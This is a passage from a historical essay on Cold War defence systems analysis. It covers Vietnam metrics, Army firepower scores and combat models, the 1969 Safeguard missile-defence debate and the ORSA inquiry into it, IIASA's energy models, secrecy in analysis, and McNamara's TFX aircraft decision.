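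The record supports the defenders on one point. Systems analysts taught their students not to treat the body count as success. In RAND's own textbook, published during the war, Quade and Boucher listed incidents, defections, body counts and captured weapons as measures of progress in Vietnam, and called them all "more or less unsatisfactory". The book also warned against counting bombing raids or tons of explosives instead of assessing what the bombing achieved.

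Enthoven complained that General Westmoreland saw no need for rigorous analysis of operations, but he seems to have had little to do with judging them himself, at least in the middle of the war. According to his oral history, he was flying to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 to review the production of bombs for Vietnam, because some people claimed there might be a shortage. This work was useful for supply but did not test what the bombs were accomplishing. At a lunch in 1967, President Johnson asked a group of young officials why intellectuals were so hostile to him. Enthoven said the main problem was Vietnam and advised Johnson to explain the war better. The lunch was about public opinion, so his advice does not show what he thought of the strategy, but it suggests he was not already telling the President that the war was failing.

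The defence is weaker as an account of the whole war. If Strauch was right that several analyses of the war reasoned like his reservoir example, some of the analysis that did exist was bad. And if there was too little analysis, McNamara bears much of the responsibility. He was Secretary of Defense until early 1968. He had made the services justify bombers and aircraft carriers with calculations, and he had the authority to demand an independent evaluation of the fighting.

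## Where the numbers came from: firepower scores in combat models

Enthoven's defence of stated assumptions works only if readers can tell which numbers are assumptions, and in studies of conventional war this was often difficult. Stockfisch (1975) traced the origins of firepower scores, which represent the fighting value of weapons and which analysts added up to compare whole armies. RAND published his report for the Air Force, *Models, Data, and War*, five years before GAO's report of the same name. Stockfisch's report contains the fullest evidence that guesses entered the studies as data, although most of these guesses came from the Army and its contractors rather than from McNamara's civilians.

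### Tables for umpires

Armies train their commanders with mock battles, and somebody has to decide who wins. The US Army's 1973 manual on controlling manoeuvres gave umpires a table of scores. A rifle was worth 1 at 300 metres, a 7.62 mm machine gun 6, a tank 32 and a TOW anti-tank missile 60. To score a unit, an umpire multiplied the number of each weapon by its score and added up the results. The manual's rules work like this in a small battle:

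| Side | Unit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Rifle company | 540 |
| | Howitzer battalion (105 mm) in support | 500 |
| | **Total** | **1,040** |
| Attacker | Two infantry companies, attacking from the front | 1,080 |
| | Tank company (600), doubled for attacking the flank | 1,200 |
| | Howitzer battalion (155 mm) in support | 900 |
| | **Total** | **3,180** |

The ratio is 3,180 ÷ 1,040, or 3.06 to 1. Against a defender in a prepared position, a mechanised attacker could advance 1,100 metres an hour over open ground at a ratio of 3 to 1, and 3,300 metres an hour at 5 to 1.

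The result depends on the rule that doubles the score of a flank attack. Without it, the attacker has 2,580 points and the ratio is 2.48, below the 3 to 1 step. Even with the rule, removing one tank (32 points, doubled to 64) lowers the ratio to 2.996. A sensible umpire would ignore such a small difference, and the manual called for umpires to temper its tables with professional judgment.

The scores were based on officers' experience, with help from rankings that the weapons' technical features made plausible. The order of the scores is easier to defend than the size of the gaps between them. For example, the heavier of two mortars scored 15 and the lighter one 12, although the heavier one fired a much bigger round and had a 50 per cent longer range. Stockfisch thought the exact values might not matter if both sides had a similar mix of weapons.

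### One mortar, forty rifles

TACSPIEL, an Army-sponsored war game of the 1960s, used a computer instead of umpires to assess the fighting. Its designers at the Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor, therefore had to decide in advance how an American infantry company compared with a Soviet one. Working with experienced officers, they counted a machine gun or automatic rifle as 3 rifles, a mortar as 40 rifles, and an American grenade launcher as one-sixth of a mortar. They based the figure for mortars on the weapons of a German company in the Second World War and on the numbers of American casualties caused by bullets and by mortars. They concluded that the American company was twice as effective against infantry as the Soviet one.

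Stockfisch reproduced their weapon counts, so a reader can repeat the calculation.

| Weapon | Blue | Red | Blue's value in rifles | Red's value in rifles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 54 | 63 | 54 | 63 |
| Machine guns and automatic rifles | 24 | 14 | 72 | 42 |
| Grenade launchers | 18 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Mortars | 3 | 2 | 120 | 80 |
| **Total** | | | **366** | **185** |

Stockfisch suspected that 40 was too high. German companies were usually short of men but probably kept their mortars in action, so they had fewer rifles for each mortar than the official tables showed. Changing the weights gives these results:

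| Weights | Blue | Red | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar worth 40 rifles, machine gun 3 (the designers' choice) | 366 | 185 | 1.98 |
| Mortar worth 20 | 246 | 145 | 1.70 |
| Machine gun worth 5 | 414 | 213 | 1.94 |
| The 1973 manual's scores: machine gun 6, grenade launcher 5, mortar 12 | 324 | 171 | 1.89 |
| Grenade launcher worth nothing, other weights as the designers chose | 246 | 185 | 1.33 |

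Blue is stronger in every row, which is a point in favour of the scores. The manual's value for a mortar is less than a third of the game designers' value, yet its scores give nearly the same ratio. But much of Blue's advantage comes from its grenade launchers, which Red did not have, so an error in their weight would not cancel out.

Stockfisch defended the officers' estimates. He thought they showed how commanders would judge their weapons at the start of a war, and that commanders would soon change the mix if fighting proved them wrong.

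### Goats and ammunition

During the 1960s the Pentagon focused more on conventional war in Europe, and analysts began to simulate whole campaigns. ATLAS, also from the Research Analysis Corporation, was one of the first models to do so. It divided the front into sectors, compared the two sides' firepower in each, and used the ratio to calculate casualties and movement. It applied its scores automatically, without an umpire who could overrule one that looked wrong.

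The Army's Combat Developments Command supplied such models with a new index based partly on laboratory research. For artillery, the Command multiplied the "lethal area" of each kind of shell by the number of rounds planners expected a gun to fire in a day. The lethal area is the ground around an explosion, weighted by the chance that a man standing there becomes a casualty. If the chance is 80 per cent over 50 square metres, 50 per cent over the next 200 and 10 per cent over another 400, the lethal area is 40 + 100 + 40 = 180 square metres.

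Scientists could measure the size and speed of shell fragments, but they had to estimate what the fragments would do to a soldier. They fired fragments at Angora goats because chimpanzees were too expensive, and based their results on nine combinations of weight and speed. Two assessors divided the fragments between them, examined the wounds, and judged how much a similar wound would hinder a soldier in tasks such as attacking for five minutes. Nobody estimated how much other surgeons would have disagreed with their judgments.

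The scientists then fitted an equation for the probability *P* that a hit disables a man:

*P* = 1 − exp[−*a*(*mv*^β − *b*)^*n*]

Here *m* is the fragment's weight and *v* its speed, and the scientists had to find the other four numbers from nine observations. They set β by drawing a curve by eye. Doubling a fragment's speed multiplies *mv*^β by four if β is 2 and by eight if β is 3. Stockfisch accepted that the work might have been good enough for its original purpose, helping designers decide how large to make the fragments. Comparing armies was a much more demanding use, and he suspected that the laboratory work made the new index look more objective than the officers' scores.

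The ammunition figures were even less certain. In his hypothetical example, a battalion's 18 howitzers score 5,900 each, or 106,200 in all. If planners assume twice as many rounds a day, the score doubles to 212,400 with the same guns. Planners based their estimates partly on past wars, but how much an army fired in those wars also depended on how much it could ship and store. General Maxwell Taylor, who had commanded in the Korean War, said when it ended that he could not judge whether his forces should have used a tenth as much ammunition or ten times as much.

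The reasoning could also become circular. Analysts used firepower indexes in models that estimated how much ammunition the Army would need, and they could then put those estimates back into the indexes.

### One scale for tanks and infantry

To produce a single number for a division, the command had to combine bullets, shells and anti-tank weapons. It gave bullets a quarter of the value of shells, on the grounds that artillery and mortars had caused 80 per cent of American casualties in the Second World War. The study it cited gave 64 per cent for north-west Europe and 69.1 per cent for the Mediterranean. A survey of 1,000 wounded prisoners in Korea, carried out before the heaviest American shelling, attributed 43 per cent of their wounds to gunshots and 23.5 per cent to shell fragments. Stockfisch conceded that this mistake had little effect on the totals, which depended mostly on the assumed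 ammunition rates.

Anti-tank weapons were harder to fit in because the index measured a division's power against people in square metres and its power against tanks in expected kills, which cannot be added together. The command therefore went back to the officers' judgments in TACSPIEL about how small units compared, and looked for a conversion rate, in square metres per tank kill, that agreed with them. Any rate from 3,631 to 11,694 did, and the command chose 3,750.

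This choice could reverse a comparison. In the table, division A uses the figures for a hypothetical division in Stockfisch's report, and division B is an invented rival with more artillery and fewer anti-tank weapons.

| | Lethal area | Tank kills | Total at 3,750 per kill | Total at 11,694 per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | 900,000 | 200 | 1,650,000 | 3,238,800 |
| Division B | 1,300,000 | 120 | 1,750,000 | 2,703,280 |

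B is stronger if the value is below 5,000 and A is stronger if it is above, and the officers' judgments are consistent with either result. This is the report's clearest example of a guess being treated as data. TACSPIEL's designers had used the officers' opinions to make a game playable. The same opinions then helped set a conversion factor in an index that appeared to come from ballistics, and nobody who saw only a division's total could have known that opinion was involved.

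Stockfisch thought better measurements would not have solved the problem. Adding scores assumes that a weapon contributes the same amount whatever else the force has. If that were true, the best army for a given budget would consist entirely of the weapon with the most points per dollar, with no need to combine tanks and infantry. The Navy's 1948 comparison of submarines had relied on the same assumption. To weight the weapons properly, analysts would have had to know how much each one adds to a particular force. Stockfisch pointed out that anyone who knew this would have little use for an index, and nobody understood combat well enough to know it.

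### How a battalion's speed became a division's

Models also needed a rule to turn a force ratio into an advance. In 1972 the Research Analysis Corporation investigated where its own rule had come from, and GAO reprinted the history. The rule began with two short papers by Army officers in 1954. Colonel A. D. Hulse had studied 20 advances by American armoured forces in the Second World War, and Lieutenant Colonel Norman Parsons had studied 32 attacks by infantry battalions. Both used only attacks that had succeeded. They described enemy resistance in words such as "light" or "heavy", and added force ratios that they called "rough and approximate". Hulse's table carried a note that it was for use in map manoeuvres.

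| Year | Document | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Army war-gaming handbook | The rough force ratios became the main headings, and the descriptions of resistance went into brackets |
| 1958 | Revised handbook | "Units" replaced "battalions" |
| 1959–60 | Army War College manual | 720 exact speeds, filled in largely by interpolation, replaced 30 ranges of speeds |
| 1963 | Quick Game manual | Yards per hour for battalions became miles per day for divisions |
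| 1969 | ATLAS, a computerised Quick Game | The speeds became part of a system for planning the Army's forces |

By 1963 the label "battalions" had been missing for so long that the Quick Game manual treated the speeds as those of divisions. To convert them to daily advances, the manual estimated how many hours a day an attacker would keep moving, using data from only two campaigns in Korea. At 3 to 1 against a prepared position, the estimate was 5.8 hours, so a speed of 500 yards an hour would become 2,900 yards, or about 1.6 miles, a day.

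He then multiplied the advance by the probability that the attack would succeed. An attack with a 50 per cent chance of success would therefore advance 0.8 miles, although in a real battle it would probably either advance much farther or fail. The original tables applied only after an umpire had decided that an attack succeeded, but the new ones gave every attack an average result.

These changes could all have been made in good faith, and several made the tables easier to use, but together they removed most of the warnings in the original papers. GAO quoted a study that found the speeds then in use had "little, if any, traceable connection with historical fact". NATO countries used values that differed by factors of three to five, so they got widely different estimates of how long they could keep fighting without nuclear weapons.

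### The test on Iwo Jima

Other models calculated losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed in 1914. His "square law" describes a battle in which each side can concentrate its fire on the enemies who are still fighting. If Red starts with *R*₀ fighters and has *R* left, Blue starts with *B*₀ and has *B* left, and each Blue fighter is *E* times as effective as a Red one, then:

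*R*₀² − *R*² = *E*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

GAO gave the example of 20 NATO tanks facing 60 from the Warsaw Pact. Under Lanchester's square law, the two forces destroy each other completely when 60² = *E* × 20², so each NATO tank has to be nine times as effective as its opponents. Lanchester's "linear law" covers battles in which neither side can concentrate its fire. The equation is then 60 = *E* × 20, so a tank three times as effective is enough. An analyst's choice of law can therefore determine whether a better tank is worth its price. GAO found that one model used the linear law for missiles fired at aircraft while another used an approximation of the square law, and it did not know which was right.

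The best-known evidence for Lanchester's theory came from the American capture of the Pacific island of Iwo Jima in 1945. J. H. Engel's 1954 paper, *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, compared predicted and actual survivors over 36 days and found the two curves very close. But Engel cautioned against concluding that he had validated the theory, and GAO reported that many other studies contradicted his result. GAO thought the theory looked sound for two forces of the same kind on open ground, but not for mixed forces among hills and smoke. Stockfisch called the evidence for it "scanty and ambiguous". One good fit is a weak reason to use the equations for a war between tanks and aircraft in Germany.

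### Models that fed other models

Some modellers tried to avoid firepower indexes by building up from small fights. A program called Carmonette simulated a platoon or company in detail, with up to 54 weapons. Analysts fitted Lanchester-type equations to its results, used the equations to model a division's battle, and extended those results to a whole theatre of war.

This avoided adding rifles to tanks, but the theatre model now treated simulated results as if they were observations. Stockfisch complained that the Pentagon was producing "pseudodata" on a large scale, and that one organisation could accept another's untested results as fact. An Army field experiment with anti-tank missiles later showed that the computer terrain in such simulations significantly misrepresented who could see whom. In Carmonette a crew had to see a target before firing at it, so such an error could change who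 hit whom and would then carry into the larger models.

### Who used the scores

Both sides in the Pentagon relied on these numbers. Enthoven and Smith wrote that the weights in the firepower scores were "largely arbitrary, with little basis in theory or combat experience". Stockfisch noticed that in their next sentence they used the scores to conclude that an American division had much more firepower than a Soviet one. They may well have been right, because the American division was much larger, and the comparison of infantry companies shows that a ratio can stay about the same even when the weights change a lot. But because they had called the weights arbitrary, they needed to show that other plausible weights would lead to the same conclusion.

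The Army put the indexes into models such as ATLAS and used the results to say what forces it needed. These results looked more sophisticated than the civilians' simple comparisons but depended on the same kind of score.

In the early 1970s Army analysts produced another set of scores. They weighted qualities such as firepower and reliability using the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the other answers. According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the whole Defense Department soon adopted these scores, then gradually abandoned them for official use because they were subjective. A 1999 student workbook from the Army's staff college still based force ratios on them.

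The best defence of scoring came from Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who developed his own scores by studying historical battles. Taylor (1997), in *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*, recalled that Dupuy knew his method was arbitrary but thought this would matter less if he applied it consistently. An arbitrary scale can be useful if an analyst scores past battles with it, observes how losses varied with the ratio of the two sides' scores, and scores the next battle in the same way. Dupuy also limited how much some weapons could add to a force's score, so that air power could not fully replace ground forces and anti-tank weapons lost value when the enemy had few tanks.

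Taylor, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, found that important models broke this rule of consistency. TACWAR, which the Joint Staff was using in 1997, applied casualty curves based on one scoring system to ratios from another. This is like using a table of temperatures in Celsius with a Fahrenheit thermometer. Even consistent scores depend on the battles they are based on. GAO had found that the casualty curves in a similar model came from 37 engagements, of which 15 were on the Japanese island of Okinawa and only two were in France. A new kind of weapon has not yet been used in battle, so someone has to guess its score.

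Stockfisch wanted the Pentagon to move many of its analysts from building models to historical research and field tests. In the meantime, he proposed questions that anyone could ask about a number in a study:

- Did somebody measure it, or did it come from a model?
- If it came from a model, has anyone tested the model independently? If not, what theory is the model based on?
- If somebody measured it, how did they design the test, and what errors could their instruments or reporting methods have caused?
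- How did officials select and combine the data on the way up the hierarchy?
- If it is a personal judgment, who made it, what experience did they have and which institution did they work for?

GAO suggested that Congress ask the same questions. For the conversion factor of 3,750, the answers would have been that nobody had measured it, that it came from officers' opinions about small units in a war game, and that a number three times as large would have fit those opinions just as well.

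## Whether outsiders could check and correct the calculations

Stockfisch's questions help only if people outside a study can get them answered. Enthoven claimed that people can challenge stated assumptions, and he could point to a critic who had corrected his staff's assumption about bomb accuracy. The 1969 US Senate debate over missile defence is a harder test of that claim. Both sides had expert analysts, billions of dollars depended on the result, and much of the argument took place in public.

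### Five per cent or twenty-five

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. McNamara had argued against building one, but in September 1967 he announced a light system called Sentinel to guard against a possible Chinese attack. In March 1969 President Nixon's administration regrouped essentially the same weapons, renamed the system Safeguard and changed its main purpose to protecting the Minuteman missiles in their silos from a Soviet attack.

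The administration suggested that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union might have 420 large SS-9 missiles, each with three warheads that could hit separate targets, for a total of 1,260 warheads against 1,000 Minutemen. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, and the Defense Department each estimated that 5 per cent of the Minutemen would survive. George Rathjens, a former head of a weapons evaluation division, estimated 25 per cent or more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter issue by opponents of Safeguard, excerpts a letter in which Rathjens confirmed both figures.

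The two men did not disagree about the mathematics. Doty (1972) wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* that the calculation needed only high school mathematics and that the same assumptions would have given the same result. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the rival estimates differed only in their assumptions about the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the hardness of the silos and how the Soviet Union would choose its targets. The explosive power of the warheads was also uncertain.

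Accuracy, explosive power and hardness all affect the chance *P* that a working warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at. A standard formula is:

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys a silo, and *c* is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. A more powerful warhead makes *r* larger, and a harder silo makes it smaller. If *r* is 2.08 times *c*, the chance of destroying the silo is 95 per cent, as Wohlstetter assumed. If *c* is a quarter larger, the chance falls to about 85 per cent.

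The most disputed assumption was that the Soviet Union could notice which missiles had failed and quickly aim others at the same silos, which analysts called reprogramming. The table shows how much reprogramming matters, using a simplified calculation that neither man made, in which one warhead in five fails to arrive. Without reprogramming, the attacker aims two warheads at 260 silos and one at each of the other 740. With perfect reprogramming, the 1,008 warheads that work are enough to hit every silo once, with 8 to spare.

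| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Minutemen surviving if failures are not replaced | Minutemen surviving if all failures are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 5% |
| 85% | 26% | 15% |

Changing just these two assumptions moves one man's estimate roughly to the other's. Both assumptions were about weapons the Soviet Union did not yet have.

### What the hearings corrected

Critics had not always been able to challenge such figures in the Senate. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a history of scientists' advice to the government, the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opposing witnesses when it considered missile defence in 1968, as was usual for it. In March 1969 a subcommittee of the Foreign Relations Committee under Senator Albert Gore invited several former presidential science advisers, who testified against the system. Machol (1982), in *The ORSA Guidelines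 Report*, called that year's debate the first in which the technological arguments were fully explored in public.

The hearings did expose assumptions. Wohlstetter said in April that there were well-known methods of replacing a very large proportion of failed missiles. Rathjens answered that he knew of no reason to believe the Soviet Union used them and did not think the United States did either. Rathjens also mistakenly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failure, and later admitted the error. Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that it could not replace 15 per cent of them.

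Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on strategic weapons, explained the practical difficulties of reprogramming in a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). A replacement missile might need mechanical adjustments that took hours, and a computer might have to work out hundreds of flight paths within seconds. The Pentagon had considered a similar scheme for Minuteman and rejected it. Garwin wrote that if he were planning the Soviet attack, he would avoid the need to reprogram by building enough warheads to aim two at every silo.

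This is roughly what Enthoven said should happen. Within a few months people could trace a large difference between two estimates to a few named assumptions and give reasons for doubting one of them. They still could not agree on that assumption, because no one could observe a Soviet attack. Doty pointed out that wartime operations research had used battle data to narrow its assumptions, whereas analysts of nuclear war used assumptions in place of data.

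Panofsky thought the quarrel over survival rates had obscured more important questions, including how few interceptors Safeguard would have. If the Soviet Union built only a few SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence, and if it built many, they would overwhelm Safeguard. Garwin believed the range in between was so narrow that the Soviet Union would have found it hard to build a force of that size even on purpose. The Soviet Union could also attack the two radars on which the defence of any Minuteman depended. Doty noted that 500 SS-9s, the highest number predicted, made the best possible case for Safeguard. A sensitivity analysis that varied the size of the Soviet force would have shown how much the case depended on that number, but the argument over survival rates of 5 and 25 per cent concerned only whether Minuteman was in danger.

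Nixon won the critical Senate vote in August 1969 by 51 to 50. A year later the Defense Department told Congress that the threat might grow considerably larger than Safeguard could handle, and that new, smaller radars would be a cheaper way to expand the defence of Minuteman. The critics had made both points in 1969. Garwin thought the department would have reached this view several years earlier if it had not been committed to selling the existing equipment. Safeguard's only completed site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

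The critics' record on these points is good, but they were judging a project they had opposed for years. The hearings gave the critics an audience and gave their opponents a chance to find their mistakes. The hearings did not make either side neutral, and half the Senate still voted for Safeguard after hearing the argument that it would not work.

### A professional society as referee

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The society appointed a committee of Caywood, Berger, Engel, Magee, Miser and Thrall (Engel 2001, *Ethics in the practice of operations research*). Wohlstetter's opponents, who were not members of the society, declined to take part in the inquiry.

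The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. It began with about ten pages of guidelines for practice, which recommended sensitivity analysis, among other things. In a 63-page appendix, the committee then judged the missile debate. It praised Wohlstetter's calculations and severely criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. All six people it faulted were critics of Safeguard.

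Some of the committee's criticism was fair. Rathjens had made mistakes, and Doty reported that several experienced policy-makers from other fields had read the report carefully and found the case against the scientists strong. But the committee applied different standards to the two sides. It accepted reprogramming because Wohlstetter had not claimed that either country could do it yet, and it spent nine pages suggesting how it might work. Panofsky had doubted "pin-down", a tactic in which submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from taking off. The committee wrote that anyone who challenged pin-down had to show that no reasonable tactic would succeed. Garwin replied that nobody had proposed even one reasonable tactic.

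The committee also concentrated on Minuteman's vulnerability and gave less than two pages to what Garwin considered the main question, whether Safeguard was worth having. It did criticise the administration there for avoiding the question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence. It said that the case for defending Minuteman was incomplete unless someone showed that the other surviving American forces could not deter an attack by themselves. If the committee had started from this sensible standard, a few percentage points of Minuteman survival would have mattered much less.

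Five members of the society's council opposed publication. They objected that the society was acting like a court without ground rules or the power to call witnesses, and that independent referees should have reviewed the report. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, the vote was 8 to 5, and two of the eight had helped to draft the report. The Federation also revealed that one committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Defense Department official responsible for strategic systems during the debate. Rathjens had earlier removed him from a position at another organisation. The Federation was a party to the dispute, but the society could have checked these facts about Berger before choosing the committee.

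Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested that it now appeared to favour the military and to assume that people with secret information must be right. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to the society's president, Robert Machol, to praise its "magnificent service" and predicted that experts would be more careful when they argued before Congress. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, defended the inquiry, saying that statisticians could properly criticise the statistics of Alfred Kinsey, the sex researcher, whether or not Kinsey called himself a statistician. He added that the committee had to limit its work somehow and that reviewing every part of the debate would have been far beyond its means.

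Edie was right that outsiders' calculations should be open to criticism. But as another analyst, Douglas Brooks, suggested, it would have been better for Wohlstetter to submit his case to a journal as a technical paper. Referees would then have examined his assumptions too, and his opponents could have answered on equal terms. Garwin asked why the society had not also examined the budget requests that the Defense Department and other agencies sent to Congress, which generally went uncontested. The calculations behind those requests probably needed an outside check more than Rathjens's did, since Wohlstetter was already checking Rathjens's.

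With one exception, the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions liked the report if they had supported missile defence and criticised it if they had opposed missile defence. This was only his impression, but it suggests that the inquiry had settled very little. He recommended that congressional committees instead hire small, balanced panels of technical consultants who would stay out of the public debate. The panels could question witnesses, demand written answers and suggest further hearings if the testimony still conflicted. Senators could then have asked a panel whether the choice of 500 missiles mattered.

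### A craft without inspectors

The guidelines received less attention than the appendix. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, admired them and offered suggestions for later versions. Giandomenico Majone, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, thought they depended on an outdated idea of science. Majone (1981), in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis*, argued that systems analysis produced new methods much faster than it discarded bad ones. Because quality control was weak, a method's survival seemed to depend more on academic fashion and outside support than on a sober assessment of what it could do.

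Majone explained this partly by the field's history. During the Second World War, analysts studied repeated operations, so they could compare the results of a new tactic they had recommended with their predictions and notice when it stopped working. Later analysts studied strategic choices that a government might make only once. So many other things affected the outcome that a good result did not prove the analysis right. Majone (1980), in *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis*, concluded that judging a study by its results was therefore either impossible or unfair.

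Majone proposed judging analysts' work as a craft. An analyst decides whether data are good enough, which details to leave out when summarising them and which of many possible models suits the problem. Analysts cannot make these decisions by formula, but experienced analysts can recognise bad ones. Majone thought the profession did not yet have enough first-class studies to derive high standards from, but that it could start with minimum standards based on known pitfalls, such as choosing the wrong measure of effectiveness or becoming committed to a solution too early.

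He also regarded every study as partly an attempt to persuade. He considered even break-even and a fortiori analysis, which Enthoven's side presented as ways of dealing with uncertainty, to be techniques of argument. He quoted Kahn and Mann's advice to find out first what one wants to recommend, and then to make it convincing to a hostile but intelligent audience. This aim does not make the techniques dishonest, since a hostile reader can check them, but it does mean that the reader should ask which comparisons the analyst left out.

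Majone's approach suits a one-off decision better than waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. It would have helped with Safeguard, because RAND's lists of pitfalls include choosing the wrong question, which both Brooks and Garwin accused the ORSA committee of doing. But Majone held that the standards of a craft are mostly unwritten and learned by example. If so, an outsider has to rely on the craft's masters to say whether a study is sound. The members of the ORSA committee were experienced analysts, and their verdict divided other experts along the same lines as the original debate.

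Others in the field shared Majone's worry. Tomlinson and Kiss (1984), in *Rethinking the Process of Operational Research and Systems Analysis*, reported that participants from eight countries and several disciplines at a 1980 seminar at the institute agreed there was a "malaise, crisis" in how the subject was formulated. They thought analysts had been wrong to separate the mathematical part of a problem from the human part.

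### Eighty reports on the world's energy

An outsider could repeat the Minuteman calculation by hand, but the institute's best-known study was far larger. Its analysts spent seven years modelling the world's energy supply and demand, and published the results in 1981. Miser (1981), in *The Practice of Applied Systems Analysis*, counted some 80 supporting technical reports, a technical book of over 800 pages, a general book of about 200 and a summary of about 60. Hugh Miser, who had served on the ORSA committee and was helping to edit the institute's handbook, wrote that analysts should keep records full enough for others to see what they had done and duplicate it if they wished.

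He also advised them to leave the technical details out of the main report, because few clients wanted to read them. Officials would get a simplified chain of reasoning, and other experts could consult the appendices. This is a sensible way to write for busy people, but an official who reads 60 pages relies on somebody else to have checked the other 80 reports, which could take an expert months.

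Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne argued in 1984 that the study's projections largely reproduced what the analysts had put into the models. Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, disputed their appraisal. An invented example shows how a model can reproduce its inputs. Suppose a program has to find the cheapest way to supply 100 units of electricity. Nuclear power costs 5.0 cents a unit and coal costs 5.2, and the analyst assumes that the country cannot build enough reactors to supply more than 60 units. The program's result is 40 units of coal power and 60 of nuclear, which is the limit the analyst entered. If the cost of nuclear power rises by 5 per cent, to 5.25 cents, the nuclear share drops to zero.

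A reader of the final projection would not see the limit or how close the costs were, and even one who found both among hundreds of other inputs in an appendix might not realise that they determined the answer. The surest way to check whether they did is to change them and rerun the model, so outsiders need a working copy of it as well as a description. Howard Raiffa, the institute's founding director, warned in 1978 against "grandiose models that try to incorporate practically everything", partly because they were difficult to validate and explain. He preferred a set of simpler models, which are also easier for outsiders to test.

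People without access to a model could still challenge what it left out. Majone wrote that energy modellers at first ignored health, safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. As the public debate over energy became more polarised, even the most technically minded analysts had to accept that engineering and economics could settle only part of it. Protesters could see that a model left out accidents without running it, but they would have had to run it to discover that a cost difference of a few per cent decided the result.

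### When the data are secret

Safeguard's critics had advantages that most outsiders lack. They could do the calculation themselves, many had advised presidents or run weapons programmes, and a Senate subcommittee wanted to hear from them. They had also learned much of what they knew while holding security clearances. Even so, Rathjens and his colleagues told ORSA that the two sides could not always agree on the facts, because some of the relevant information was classified and much of the rest was incomplete.

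Secrecy weakened the critics' arguments too. Doty wrote that only classified data could show in detail why a pin-down attack was beyond Soviet abilities. He asked readers to accept that the Defense Department would not have carelessly left the country open to one. He may well have been right, but he was asking readers to trust a department that he was otherwise asking to justify its assumptions.

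Officials could also misreport advice that outsiders were not allowed to read. When McNamara announced Sentinel in 1967, he named seven scientists who had advised against a defence designed to stop a Soviet attack. He did not mention that six of them had also opposed the smaller system he was announcing, as *Advice and Dissent* records. Later John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited a confidential committee report in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell objected that Foster had credited the committee with recommendations it had not made, but Drell could correct him only because he had served on it.

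People inside the government can criticize a secret study, but they often share its assumptions, as was true of the people RAND briefed on its 1952 comparison of bombers and missiles. Outsiders may see a study too late to affect the decision. Wohlstetter's team finished its study of bomber bases in 1954. Majone noted that the government declassified it in 1962 and that the first discussion of it in a professional journal appeared in 1964. By then the Air Force had long since acted on the study's advice.

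## Whether numbers gave judgments authority they had not earned

Critics charged that officials who could not check a study believed it too readily because it contained numbers. To prove this, a critic has to show that presenting a judgment as a calculation influenced decisions, and that it gave the judgment more weight than its evidence warranted. The second part is harder to prove. RAND's study of bomber bases changed Air Force policy, but perhaps only because it was right. A number can also affect a decision without convincing anyone, if the official in charge refuses to consider proposals that come without one.

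### One aircraft for two services

The political scientist Robert Art thought McNamara had gained power by demanding cost-effectiveness analysis, which only he and his small staff knew how to do. In a passage from his 1968 book on the TFX aircraft, which Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* reprints, Art argued that this demand turned experienced officers into novices. It made their customary grounds for a decision "insufficient or invalid, or both", so they had lost the argument before anybody compared the evidence.

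In 1961 the Air Force wanted a low-flying strike aircraft and the Navy wanted a fighter to defend its ships. McNamara ordered them to develop a single aircraft, the TFX (later the F-111), which officials expected to save $1 billion. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013) describes the contest between Boeing and General Dynamics to build it. About 250 experts marked each design from 0 to 10 on many items, then weighted the marks to give a total out of 1,000. In the fourth and final round, General Dynamics led by about 8 points.

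The officers did not treat this small lead as decisive. The selection board unanimously recommended Boeing, and the military heads of both services agreed. The chairman of the Air Force Council told the Senate that performance in war should outweigh everything else. In November 1962 McNamara nevertheless chose General Dynamics, with the support of the civilian secretaries of the Air Force and Navy. No Secretary of Defense had reversed a selection board's recommendation before. McNamara said that General Dynamics had more realistic costs, a less risky design and more parts shared by the two versions.

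| Figure | General Dynamics | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' score out of 1,000 | 662.4 | 654.2 |
| Parts identical in both versions | 85% | 60% |
| Company's estimate of labour per pound of aircraft | 21.0 hours | 20.2 hours |
| Total cost, as adjusted by the Air Force | $5.80 billion | $5.39 billion |

These figures were weak support for McNamara's choice. Witnesses from both sides agreed at the Senate hearings that "commonality" had no clear definition. Boeing had lightened its naval version by making some parts in the same shape but from thinner metal, which lowered its commonality percentage. Boeing's labour estimate was optimistic compared with the Air Force's standard of 37 hours, but so was its rival's. McNamara dismissed the Air Force's cost totals, which favoured Boeing, as too unreliable. When a government auditor asked to see the cost data behind McNamara's view, he replied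 that he had the figures in his head.

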